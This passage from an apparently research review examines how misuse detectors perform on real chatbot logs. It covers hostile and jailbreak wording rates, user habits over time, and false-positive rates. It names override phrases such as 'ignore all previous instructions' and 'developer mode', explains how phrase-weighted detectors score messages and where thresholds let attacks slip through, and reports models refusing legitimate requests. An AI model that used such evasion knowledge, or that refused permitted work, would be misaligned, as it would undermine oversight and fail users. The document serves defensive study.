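The extra help came with more harmful replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of GPT-5.4's worst reply rose from 1.4 at the start to 2.7 when the user gave an explanation and to 2.1 when the user didn't. A dishonest user could give the same explanation as the marketing student, so a provider can't simply accept every stated purpose.

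The simulation illustrates the weakness noted earlier in Mishra and colleagues' detector, since a successful explanation and a successful jailbreak can produce the same decline in refusals. It doesn't show how often real people explain themselves.

Refusals annoy people even when nothing dangerous is involved. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated replies to general-knowledge questions. They liked refusals less than wrong answers, although they recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were infrequent. A user whose work often triggers refusals may become irritated even when the explanations are good.

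That irritation is weak evidence of a person's motive. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while whether the request had a harmless or harmful motive explained 0.04%. The study measured people's opinions, not what they typed next, but because those opinions depended so little on motive, a provider would have trouble inferring bad intent from such reactions.

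The reasons models give for refusing may also provoke users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and found that most of them mainly justified their refusals by saying the request was wrong. That may be fair when the request is harmful, but a nurse who asks about a lethal dose and is told the same thing has reason to be offended.

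*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who had used chatbots for mental health support, found that responses to refusals ranged from later acceptance to abandoning the chatbot. A detector that counts persistence after a refusal would miss the people who left, however poorly the refusal met their needs.

Users sometimes get angry before the model refuses. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI assistants with increasingly abusive messages during a harmless task. In 62 of 384 conversations, the assistant eventually said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. If the user then insisted on finishing the task, the log would contain hostility, a refusal and persistence, even though the user had requested nothing prohibited.

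### How common is hostile wording?

The most detailed count is in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* by Zeng, Hasan and He (2026). They ran two detectors on 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain about 1.5 million user messages to 25 models.

The first detector is meant to find hostility or pressure directed at the model. It searches for word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats, profanity and attempts to override the model's rules. The second is OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores toxic content whether the user is abusing the model or asking it to write something abusive. The classifier can miss a jailbreak prompt because the prompt may contain no toxic words. It can also flag a polite request for a racist joke that matches none of the first detector's word patterns.

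The detectors rarely agreed. Of 31,755 messages that matched a word pattern, only 3,240 also had a moderation label for harassment or hate.

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. These figures greatly overstate mistreatment, partly because they include requests for sexual or violent content. Zeng, Hasan and He therefore kept the word patterns but only the harassment and hate labels from the moderation classifier, which together flagged 3.00% of messages. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge samples of the flagged messages to estimate how many mistreated the assistant.

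| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Harassment or hate label only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

The estimated 13,500 messages are 0.90% of the total. Most of them are not about anger, because the estimate includes jailbreak attempts and pressure for sexual content. The word patterns were much more precise for some categories than for others.

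| Category | Share of messages flagged | Precision | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak wording | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Pressure for sexual content | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Threats | 0.023% | 49.3% | 0.01% |
| Manipulation, such as false authority | 0.002% | 39.1% | 0.001% |
| Insults | 0.086% | 30.0% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive demands | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
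| Hate toward a group | 0.010% | 1.3% | Under 0.001% |

Nearly nine in ten profanity flags were wrong, typically because the word patterns matched fiction, role-play, quotations or code rather than swearing at the model. The patterns for aggressive demands also matched many ordinary prompts that asked for a "yes or no" answer. Profanity, insults and threats aimed at the model made up about 0.13% of messages, or one in 800.

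The true rates could be higher, because the word patterns miss hostility phrased in unusual ways. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment. That share is far above 0.90%, but 29 messages from one part of the data are too few to generalize from, and all four cases involved role-play or pressure for content, not insults or threats. The precision figures are also uncertain, because the human check of the word patterns covered only profanity.

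### Copied templates and growing frustration

Much of the jailbreak wording was copied. The 6,403 flagged jailbreak messages contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one well-known template accounted for 191 of them. Across all categories, 37.4% of the messages flagged by word patterns exactly repeated an earlier one. The number of flags therefore overstates how many people came up with their own way around the rules. Many may have pasted in something they found online to see whether it worked.

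Some of the jailbreak patterns were also broad. One matched any request for an answer without warnings or disclaimers, which might come from someone who just wants a shorter recipe. About 14% of the jailbreak flags came only from three broad patterns.

Coercive wording, which includes jailbreaks and aggressive demands, was most common at the start of a conversation, appearing in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. This is consistent with people arriving with a prepared prompt.

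Insults, threats and other emotional hostility rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the rate more than doubled between the second message and the twelfth, so the increase isn't just due to calmer people leaving early. Zeng, Hasan and He attribute it to growing frustration. That is plausible, but most of these flags were for profanity, which had 11.5% precision, and a long role-play that becomes more explicit would produce a similar rise.

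Hostility was also more likely after the model refused or apologized. The odds that the user's next message matched a hostile word pattern were about twice as high after a refusal as otherwise, adjusting for features such as conversation length. They were still 1.7 times as high when the adjustment included whether the user's previous message was hostile. However, the patterns include jailbreak wording, so some of the matches were users calmly trying again with a jailbreak template.

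After an apology, 3.16% of users' next messages were flagged, compared with 1.66% otherwise. More than half of the genuine apologies the researchers checked came without a useful answer, and a user who keeps getting apologies instead of working code may well swear.

### Why a site for comparing models inflates these rates

Visitors to the LMSYS site often came to test models and needed no account, so they had little to lose by trying to break the rules. Users of an ordinary chatbot who did the same could lose their saved conversations or a paid subscription.

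The choice of models also attracted provocative users. The share of first messages with a harassment or hate label varied about 36-fold between models, or 15-fold without duplicate openings. Because these were first messages, the model's replies could not have provoked them. After the first reply, the rates varied only about sevenfold. Users seem to have brought many of their provocations to models with weak or no safety training, although some may have prepared a prompt for one particular model.

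Short conversations also inflate the rate of jailbreak wording per message. Just over half of the user messages in this dataset are first messages, where jailbreak wording is most common. On a service where people write six messages per conversation, only a sixth would be first messages, so the rate would be lower even if people opened their conversations in the same way.

As a rough comparison with an ordinary chatbot, Shao and colleagues found that something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of Claude conversations. Adversarial intent was the cause in only 0.6% of those, or about 0.3% of all conversations. But Anthropic had already removed up to 5% of the sample for breaking its rules, so this figure probably leaves out some adversarial conversations.

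### Persistence, anger and jailbreak templates

Persistence after a refusal is weak evidence of misuse unless the refusal was correct. Most people who kept writing in Kireyev's samples were still pursuing the original request, and the simulations show why an honest user would do the same. No study here compares how often harmless and harmful users persist, so persistence could still be somewhat more common among misusers. But a detector that counts persistence without checking whether the refusal was correct would be much more likely to wrongly flag a biologist than someone who asks for recipes.

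The changes a user makes between attempts are a better clue here, as they are for rewording in general. After a refusal, an honest user may add details that narrow the request, such as the course it is for or the drug a patient already takes. These details aren't conclusive, because honest people also reword requests without explaining them, and people planning misuse can invent a consistent story.

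Anger is weaker evidence of misuse. A word-pattern detector that flagged a user for insulting the model would usually be wrong, and a real insult may only mean that the model had failed for the third time. Someone who wants help with a scam can also be polite, and the earlier comparison of toxicity scores found that some users praise a model for breaking its rules.

Jailbreak templates are the strongest of these signs because they usually show an attempt to bypass the rules. They are weaker evidence of what the person wants to do next, and identical templates from many accounts may only mean that many people copied the same post. The accompanying request is better evidence of intent. Someone who uses a template to get a rude limerick has broken the provider's rules but poses a much smaller risk than someone who uses one to get working malware.

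## How do people use chatbots across sessions and months?

Most people use a chatbot on only a few days, while a small group of regular users produces a large share of the conversations. Regular users tend to behave differently from the start, and on average people's habits change little after the first few conversations. But the topics and timing of their conversations still vary with the calendar and with events in their lives. These findings are relevant to Assumption 4, that departure from a user's own past is suspicious, and Assumption 5, that high volume or near-identical prompts are abuse.

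### Many light users and a few heavy ones

Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days on which people used Copilot follows a power law with an exponential cutoff. In such a distribution, the number of people active on *d* days is proportional to

*d*⁻ᵃ · *e*⁻ᵇᵈ,

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *a* were 2, about four times as many people would be active on one day as on two, and four times as many on two days as on four. The second factor makes the very heaviest users rarer still. An average says little about anyone in a population like this, because most people are well below it and a few are far above it.

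Other services show the same imbalance. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) analyzed a field experiment on a chatbot platform where each of 9,586 users had a single endless thread. They averaged 1.7 sessions of about seven minutes each, so at least 28% had only one session. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 2% of the WildChat users who generated fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. Even among InVivoGPT's donors, who all had at least 100 conversations, the standard deviation in conversations per person (531) was larger than the average (461).

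People who make many requests in a day may not use a chatbot on many days. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) studied a hospital tool for searching patient records and defined the top fifth of users by tasks per active day. These 527 people had a median of 5 tasks per active day, compared with 2 for everyone else, and a median of 7 active days, compared with 3. But 64 of them had used the tool on only one day. A detector would flag those 64 people if it counted requests per day, but not if it counted active days.

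How much people use a chatbot also depends on their job. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, was growing within firms that had already adopted it and was especially heavy among early-career workers. A company-wide usage limit would therefore probably flag junior staff more often than their managers.

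### Heavy users differ from their first conversations

Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became frequent Copilot users already behaved differently from other users early on. They had more conversations per day, sent more messages in each, wrote longer sentences and brought more professional tasks.

Their subjects differed less than one might expect.

| Share of Copilot conversations | Users active 1–10 days | Users active 26 days or more |
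|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Pornographic content | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Across all thirty subjects, moving about 15% of the heavy users' conversations to other subjects would give them the same mix as the light users. The heaviest users mostly asked for the same things as everyone else, though somewhat more of their requests were for work. This is evidence against the idea in Assumption 5 that heavy use signals misuse. However, the comparison excludes likely bots, and harmless and dangerous questions can have the same subject label, such as "health".

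### How an average can change while individuals don't

Between April and September 2024, Copilot's users as a group seemed to be learning to use it. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Users' sentences grew to about 1.5 times their starting length.

Hicke and Tomlinson tested whether individuals had changed by dividing each person's active days into four equal parts and comparing the first with the last. Sentence length, their measure of message complexity, rose by only 6–10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 0–2%. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and the differences between people with different activity levels about ten times as large. Some trends ran in opposite directions. For example, the number of messages per conversation rose in the population but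 fell over time for people active on 11 to 25 days.

The population's habits changed because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. For example, if 100 newcomers who write 16-word sentences join 100 people who write 10-word sentences, the average rises by 30%, to 13 words, even though no one has changed. To test this explanation, the researchers took people active on one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. Later arrivals already showed the population's new habits.

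The completion figures are the least reliable of these results. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot had completed each task. When the two researchers judged a sample of WildChat conversations themselves, they agreed on only 62% (a kappa of 0.25). They disagreed mainly about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user wrote only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was.

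Growth in volume can be misleading in the same way. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used browsing records from US desktop computers to track ChatGPT use between October 2024 and July 2025. Sessions per household in the sample tripled. Let *a* be the share of households that used ChatGPT and *q* the average number of sessions among those that did, so that sessions per household are *v* = *aq*. If *a* and *q* change by Δ*a* and Δ*q*, then

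Δ*v* = *q*Δ*a* + *a*Δ*q* + Δ*a*Δ*q*,

with *a* and *q* at their starting values. The first term, from new households, accounted for 65.5% of the growth. The second, from more sessions per household, accounted for 14.9%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 19.6%. These shares imply that the number of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold as a share of the sample, while sessions per using household grew by about 30%. A provider that saw traffic triple and concluded that its customers had become three times as active would be badly wrong.

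Comparing old and new customers at one moment can't separate learning from differences between people either. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as model and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn through experience, but acknowledges that early adopters may always have been different and that those who had poor results may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time, and their results make differences between people the likelier explanation for most of the gap. But their data cover six months of Copilot use in 2024, so they can't rule out more learning on a newer product.

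Small average changes also don't prove that each person is steady. If half of users write longer messages and the other half shorten theirs by the same amount, the average stays flat. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that different users may change in different directions. Averaging over a quarter of someone's history also hides a busy week. Their results show that people don't generally drift in one direction, but that isn't enough information for a detector to treat a change in one person as strange.

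### Do people's uses narrow or widen?

Hicke and Tomlinson also counted how many different purposes and subjects appeared in each part of a person's history. In Copilot, both counts fell by about 10–30% from the first part to the last, which the researchers interpret as people trying many things and then keeping what works. In WildChat, light and moderate users' chats became more varied over time, while the heaviest users' chats showed no clear change. The topics of InVivoGPT's donors also became more diverse.

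Several things could explain the disagreement. Copilot was attached to a search engine and the study lasted six months, whereas the donors' histories covered about two years in which ChatGPT gained new abilities. Some of the widening in WildChat may come from shared IP addresses, because a second person's requests would look like new interests of the first. Until researchers separate these causes, neither a new kind of request nor a shrinking range is good evidence that an account has a new user.

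### Habits that form in three to five conversations

The way people phrase requests is steadier than what they request. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that regular WildChat users added a new type of task in about two of every three conversations. They also studied the wording around the task, such as "can you help me" or "please". The number of types of wording after *i* conversations closely followed

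types ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450.

That is about 2.2 types after five conversations and 3.5 after twenty, compared with about 14 types of task. Most people settled on their usual phrasing within three to five conversations. Shuffling the order of each person's conversations made the trend toward more similar wording disappear, so the trend reflects a real change over time.

Users settled into their own ways of wording their opening messages. By the same distance measure as before, Zhu and colleagues found that a user's consecutive opening messages were about 0.08 to 0.11 apart, while opening messages from different users were about 0.156 apart. A detector could in principle use this gap to notice when someone else is using an account, but these are averages, and the distances between individual messages probably overlap a good deal.

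Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues believe early choices reinforce themselves, and they fit a statistical model that allows for differences between users. But early use of "please" is itself one of those differences, so the model can't fully separate a habit formed on the chatbot from lifelong politeness. The distinction hardly matters for a detector, since the wording is stable in either case.

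Ordinary events, such as switching models, can disturb these habits. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Each person's last messages to GPT-3.5 were usually very similar to each other, but their distance from that person's first messages to GPT-4 was typically 0.1 to 0.2, a range that includes the average distance between two different people. A detector that looks for thieves by changes in writing style could therefore flag customers who had just switched models.

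People's phrasing also changes with the subject. The difference between their requests for emotional support and their other requests was nearly twice the difference between random groups of their conversations. This was the largest shift of any task type. Someone who normally sends terse coding requests may look like a different person when writing about a divorce.

### Gaps, reopened threads and time of day

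InVivoGPT conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 198.7 hours, or more than eight days. A few very long gaps can produce figures like these. For example, if 99 conversations last ten minutes each and one spans 68 days because the user returns to it, the average is about 16.5 hours. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) similarly found that most pauses between messages were short, while some lasted several days.

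Shi, Gu and Zhu measured how often people reopen ChatGPT conversations. They defined "session" more narrowly than this section has so far, as activity within a single conversation, with a new session starting whenever a household loaded that conversation more than an hour after last loading it. They found 409,133 sessions for 263,008 conversations, or about 1.6 per conversation within a calendar month. When a household loaded another conversation in between, the median gap before it returned to the first was 82 minutes.

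The exact cutoff made little difference. A 30-minute cutoff gave 4.9% more sessions, and a two-hour cutoff gave 4.4% fewer. The records cover only desktop computers, so they miss people who continued on a phone. They also include people who reopened a conversation only to reread it.

The time between messages can change what a series of them means. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that signals of curiosity in one conversation may suggest a psychological risk if they recur over ten weekly sessions. The same reasoning applies to misuse. Someone who asks ten questions about a company's staff in an afternoon could be preparing for a job interview, but a question every week for months needs another explanation. A monitor can't distinguish these cases in a reopened thread without timestamps.

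What people ask also varies by time of day, day of the week and date. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report covers conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by April 16 they had dropped sharply.

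*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar rhythms in 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common on weekends. Religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. On desktops, work and careers were the top subject during office hours, while on phones health was the top subject at every hour. The study ranks subjects without giving their shares, so the size of most of these shifts is unclear.

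These patterns are aggregated across many people, so they don't show how regular any one person's hours are. The same curves could come from a million people with fixed routines or from a million who log in at random times but ask for recipes when they are hungry. A detector that treats a 4 a.m. login as suspicious needs data on how often that person normally logs in at that hour, which none of these studies reports.

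### When one address is not one person

To study individuals in WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson removed hashed IP addresses that were probably shared networks. They excluded any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. The 3,099 addresses they removed were fewer than 0.2% of the total but held about 21% of the conversations (677,000, or an average of 218 per address).

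A university, an office or a mobile network could plausibly produce a record like that. A detector that treated each address as a user would treat everyone on the network as one extremely active person who wrote at all hours, in several languages, and constantly changed the subject. It might also attribute one visitor's jailbreak attempt to everyone else on the network.

The filter must also have removed some real people. The average InVivoGPT donor had 461 conversations, almost three times the limit, and someone who travels or uses a VPN can appear in more than three countries. Excluding such people makes users look lighter and more regular than they are. Hicke and Tomlinson needed a rule like this to analyze the data, but a provider that used it to identify suspicious accounts would flag many of its most active customers.

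The opposite error is to count one person as several. Gupta and colleagues combined 12,947 IP addresses into about 10,082 likely users, so treating each address as a person would have overstated the number of users by about 28%.

Shared accounts cause the same confusion as shared addresses. If a parent uses an account for invoices and a teenager uses it for physics homework, their combined history looks like one person's.

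### Harmless repetition

The templated traffic in WildChat-4.8M resembles what Assumption 5 is looking for. Hicke and Tomlinson identified 774 templates, and the ten most common made up over 15% of the dataset. After the Zexy chatbot described earlier, the largest were these:

| What the template requests | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 |
| Synthetic examples of different styles of thinking | 44,020 |
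| Articles in Russian about films and series* | 33,691 |
| A check of whether a text is a job description* | 24,949 |
| Questions and answers in Vietnamese | 21,045 |
| Labels for names and concepts in text, especially financial | 18,348 |
| Lists of ingredients in a standard format | 17,099 |
| Translations of recipes from English into French | 15,589 |
| Summaries of job descriptions* | 14,185 |

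*Template tells the model to ignore earlier instructions.

Most of this templated use is routine office work or hobby programming. One recipe website used the chatbot to translate ingredients 15,589 times, much as it would have used older translation software. Most of these templates arrived in bursts, so a rule that flags sudden increases would have caught them too.

A search for jailbreak wording would probably flag the three templates marked with an asterisk, which together account for 72,825 conversations. They include a direction to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase familiar from jailbreak prompts. Whoever wrote them probably only wanted to stop earlier text from affecting the answer. High volume, near-identical prompts and jailbreak wording would all point to misuse, even though the task was sorting job advertisements.

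Some of the templates are harder to judge. Someone who requests tens of thousands of film articles and tells the model never to mention the prompt may be filling a junk website. Synthetic examples could help train a rival model, which may break a provider's terms. The list covers only the most common templates, so the other 764 could include spam or propaganda. WildChat was also free, which probably attracted people who didn't want to pay for automated access. Templated traffic is often mundane, but we can't tell from this list how often it is harmful on a paid service.

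Removing every templated conversation reduced the surges by more than half but still left unusually many users and conversations, probably because the rule missed scripts with more varied openings. The share of conversations from returning addresses also dropped during the surges, another sign that many of the new addresses were not people.

People can also produce near-identical prompts by hand. Gupta and colleagues describe a WildChat user who asked for the same time-travel romance about a news editor named Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations. The user sent one long prompt on June 28, sent a slightly revised version 43 minutes later, and was still adjusting it on July 7. Other users requested variations of the same story for months. Some were probably dissatisfied with the results, but Gupta and colleagues argue that many enjoyed reading version after version. More than a third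 of the English conversations they studied involved fiction, even if few users repeated a request this persistently.

Templated traffic is therefore a good sign of automation only when it is also faster or larger than a person could manage. Templating is weak evidence of purpose. A monitor could group the repeated prompts and judge the template once, along with a sample of the changing content. This would take less work than reading 15,589 recipe translations, and it would also work for many versions of a phishing email.

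### Is a personal baseline fairer than one threshold?

Providers can judge activity against one limit for everybody or against each account's own past. A simple personal baseline uses

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *x* is this week's activity, *m* is the account's usual weekly average and *s* is its usual standard deviation. Suppose one detector flags anyone with more than 50 conversations in a week, and another flags anyone whose *z* is above 3.

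| | Usual week | This week | Fixed limit of 50 | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before an exam | 2 ± 1 | 10 | Not flagged | Flagged (*z* = 8) |
| Programmer on a new project | 40 ± 20 | 60 | Flagged | Not flagged (*z* = 1) |

Switching from a fixed limit to a personal baseline would stop a provider from flagging people like the programmer just for using the product a lot. But it would flag people like the student, who have a quiet, regular history and suddenly need help. Since most users are light users, the switch could even increase the number of people flagged wrongly.

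New users are the biggest practical problem. Someone with one or two sessions has no meaningful average, and many people never have more than that. A provider could start with the average of similar users and gradually give more weight to the person's own record:

baseline = (*n* · *m* + *k* · *g*) / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of weeks on record, *g* is the group's average and *k* controls how long the group counts. With *g* at 5 conversations a week and *k* at 8, a newcomer who averages 20 conversations would have a baseline of 8 after two weeks and 17 after 32 weeks. Because heavy users differ from the start, their first few conversations could help a provider choose the right group. But Zhu and colleagues found that people who stayed longer had used more varied wording at first, so the early conversations of long-term users may be a poor guide to their later style.

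Life events cause a different problem because the person's behavior really has changed. A diagnosis, a new job or a baby can change what someone asks about, when they ask and how much, all in the same week. Some changes are predictable for whole groups, so a provider could compare an account's tax questions in April with everyone else's, but it can't do that for a divorce. A new product can also make a customer look different. According to Anthropic, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt.

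When people share an account, its baseline combines their habits and doesn't describe any one person. Their varied habits produce a large standard deviation, which makes an intruder harder to detect, yet a relative who joins the account may still trigger an alarm. A provider could keep a separate baseline for each device, but people also share tablets and replace phones.

OpenAI already uses habits of this kind to estimate whether an account's owner is under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses signals such as the account's age, the usual times of activity and patterns of use over time. According to OpenAI's help page on age prediction, a later change in the estimate can move an adult into the version for teenagers, but the adult can reverse this by verifying their age. Misuse detection has no equally simple check, because users have no document to prove that a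 sudden interest in chemistry is innocent.

A change in behavior is most relevant to stolen accounts, where a different person really is using the account. Even then, a thief can read the saved conversations and imitate the owner's subjects and style. Someone who opens an account to commit fraud has no honest history to compare against, and after a few weeks a personal baseline would treat the fraud as normal. Assumption 4 is therefore a reasonable basis for checking who is using an account, particularly when the device and location change too, but it is a poor way to judge what a person intends.

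## How often do detectors flag harmless conversations?

In tests on real chatbot logs, detectors have flagged anywhere from none to about 90% of the conversations that researchers took to be harmless. Some of the better detectors flag about 1% or fewer. Even that rate is a problem, because misuse is probably so rare that most flags would still be on harmless users, and anyone with many conversations has many chances to be flagged.

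### A scoring formula tested on WildChat

Corll tested the formula described under Assumption 6 on 10,066 harmless conversations and 588 attacks. It flagged 121 of the harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%, and 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%.

The detector searches each message for suspicious phrases without using an AI model, and it weights the phrases by category. For example, telling the model that it is now in "developer mode" counts 0.5, and claiming that an administrator has given permission counts 0.3. The conversation's score starts with the score of its most suspicious message, so one blatant message counts in full. The detector then adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain a suspicious phrase, so milder messages add up. The repetition bonus ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so the user who kept asking for camp themes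 would not trigger it by typing "give me 20 more".

Suppose someone is playing a fantasy game with a chatbot. Two of the player's four messages begin "you are now in character as", first for an innkeeper and then for a dragon. If each counts 0.5, the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.725, just over the blocking threshold of 0.7. With only one such message, it would score 0.61 and not be blocked.

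All 121 false alarms came from 10,000 real WildChat conversations. The phrases that caused them appeared in role-play, in discussions of what AI can do and in fiction with authority figures. Corll also tested the detector on six handwritten harmless conversations and 60 artificial ones that each contained a single suspicious message, and it flagged none of them. The result for the 60 is weak evidence, because one suspicious message among three or four ordinary ones can't reach the threshold unless it matches two categories.

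Corll used only WildChat conversations with at least three user messages, all labeled non-toxic. Leaving out shorter conversations probably raised the false-positive rate compared with WildChat as a whole, where most conversations have a single user message. Leaving out toxic ones probably lowered it. A few of the 121 may have been real jailbreak attempts, which often contain no toxic words.

The recall figure is more doubtful. Corll built most of the attacks by combining sentences from a collection of adversarial prompts, choosing ones that fit the detector's categories. On two other collections, where the attackers used innocent language, the formula caught none of the attacks.

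The effect of changing one weight also shows how artificial the attacks were. When Corll raised the weight on the share of messages with a suspicious phrase from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Many of the attacks had a phrase worth 0.3 in every message, so adding 0.400 brought them all to the 0.7 threshold at once. Real misusers would be less uniform, so 90.8% is probably an overestimate.

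### A monitor for hacking requests

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a monitor to detect help with hacking. It scores passages using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and flags a conversation if any passage scores above a threshold. The researchers used a validation set to choose two thresholds, one meant to flag at most 5% of the set's harmless conversations and the other at most 1%. They then applied both thresholds to other harmless material.

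| Harmless material | Flagged at the 5% setting | Flagged at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3,217 coding sessions from SWE-chat | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| 3,454 test conversations with AI agents | 5.44% | 0.98% |
| 750 requests about computer security | 5.73% | 2.00% |

The rate for the test conversations is close to 5% by design, because they came from the same sources as the validation set. Ordinary programmers in SWE-chat triggered the monitor about a tenth as often. Most of their work presumably looked nothing like hacking, whereas the 750 security requests came from a test of whether models wrongly refuse legitimate security questions.

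False alarm rates also varied with the source of the test conversations. At the 5% setting, the monitor flagged 2.5% of the harmless conversations the team had generated, 6.9% of those from deployment, and 9.6% and 19.3% of those from two outside suppliers. The 19.3% figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Still, a company that tested its monitor only on conversations it had generated would have expected far fewer false alarms than it would get in actual use.

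Long sessions give the monitor more passages to misjudge, and the longest SWE-chat session had about a million tokens. Alfano and colleagues divided the sessions by length into six groups of 339 to 687 each, but at the 5% setting the monitor flagged only about 18 sessions in total, too few to show how its error rate changes with length. In sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, it flagged fewer than two alternative monitors of similar design did.

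Three language models that read whole sessions each flagged between zero and three of the 3,217 sessions. They aren't quite comparable to a monitor that must decide as the text arrives, because they had the full text and used their own thresholds. But their low rates suggest that a provider with time to read the whole session could avoid many false alarms.

### Why the same detector gives different rates

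A detector's false-positive rate depends on the population as well as the detector. The detector scores every conversation and flags those above a threshold, so the rate is higher in populations where harmless people more often write things that resemble misuse. Four other tests show how large this effect can be.

The earliest of these figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports how often Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers flagged harmless chemistry questions from two standard exams for AI models, one fairly general and one written to challenge experts. On the harder exam, the classifiers flagged about one harmless question in four.

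*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. A detector called ProtectAI v2 rarely flagged ordinary web pages, but in one test it flagged most of the harmless output from the agents' software tools. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password. Across all the detectors, error rates on ordinary text didn't predict error rates on tool output.

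Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector that measures how a message would shift a model's internal settings and compares that with the shift from unsafe prompts. They chose a threshold using 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel, then applied that threshold to 2,000 WildChat conversations.

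Mishra and colleagues wrote a harmless conversation to match each artificial attack in their benchmark, with the same number of messages and a similar topic. They also ran their detector on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations after filtering out those with unsafe keywords.

| Detector | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | General chemistry questions: 1.5% | Expert-level chemistry questions: 26.1% |
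| ProtectAI v2, in *Passing the Test You Trained On* | Web pages: 0.5% | Tool output: 66.9% |
| Detector tested by Sheta and colleagues | Synthetic conversations: 8.7% | WildChat conversations: 90.9% |
| Weighted sum, Mishra and colleagues | ShareGPT conversations: 0% | Harmless twins of attacks: 72.5% |

The 90.9% includes some correct flags, because a manual check found jailbreak templates among the 2,000 WildChat conversations. Length also contributed to the gap between the synthetic and WildChat conversations, because the detector judged each conversation by its most suspicious part and the WildChat ones were longer than the synthetic ones, which were mostly two messages long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the role-play, emotional language and technical instructions in real conversations.

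A provider could raise the detector's threshold to flag fewer harmless conversations, but the detector would then miss more attacks. When Sheta and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, the best version of the detector caught only 51% of the attacks.

The weighted sum from Mishra and colleagues flagged 0% of the ShareGPT conversations, but nearly three-quarters of the harmless twins at the same threshold. People whose ordinary work resembles an attack would therefore be flagged often, despite the low average rate. A neural network trained on the same signs flagged 20% of the ShareGPT conversations, while a version trained to ignore differences between types of attack flagged none.

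The mix of users can therefore change the rate even if the detector stays the same. If 10% of a person's chemistry questions are expert-level and the rest are general, the rates in the table give an average of

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 26.1% ≈ 4.0%.

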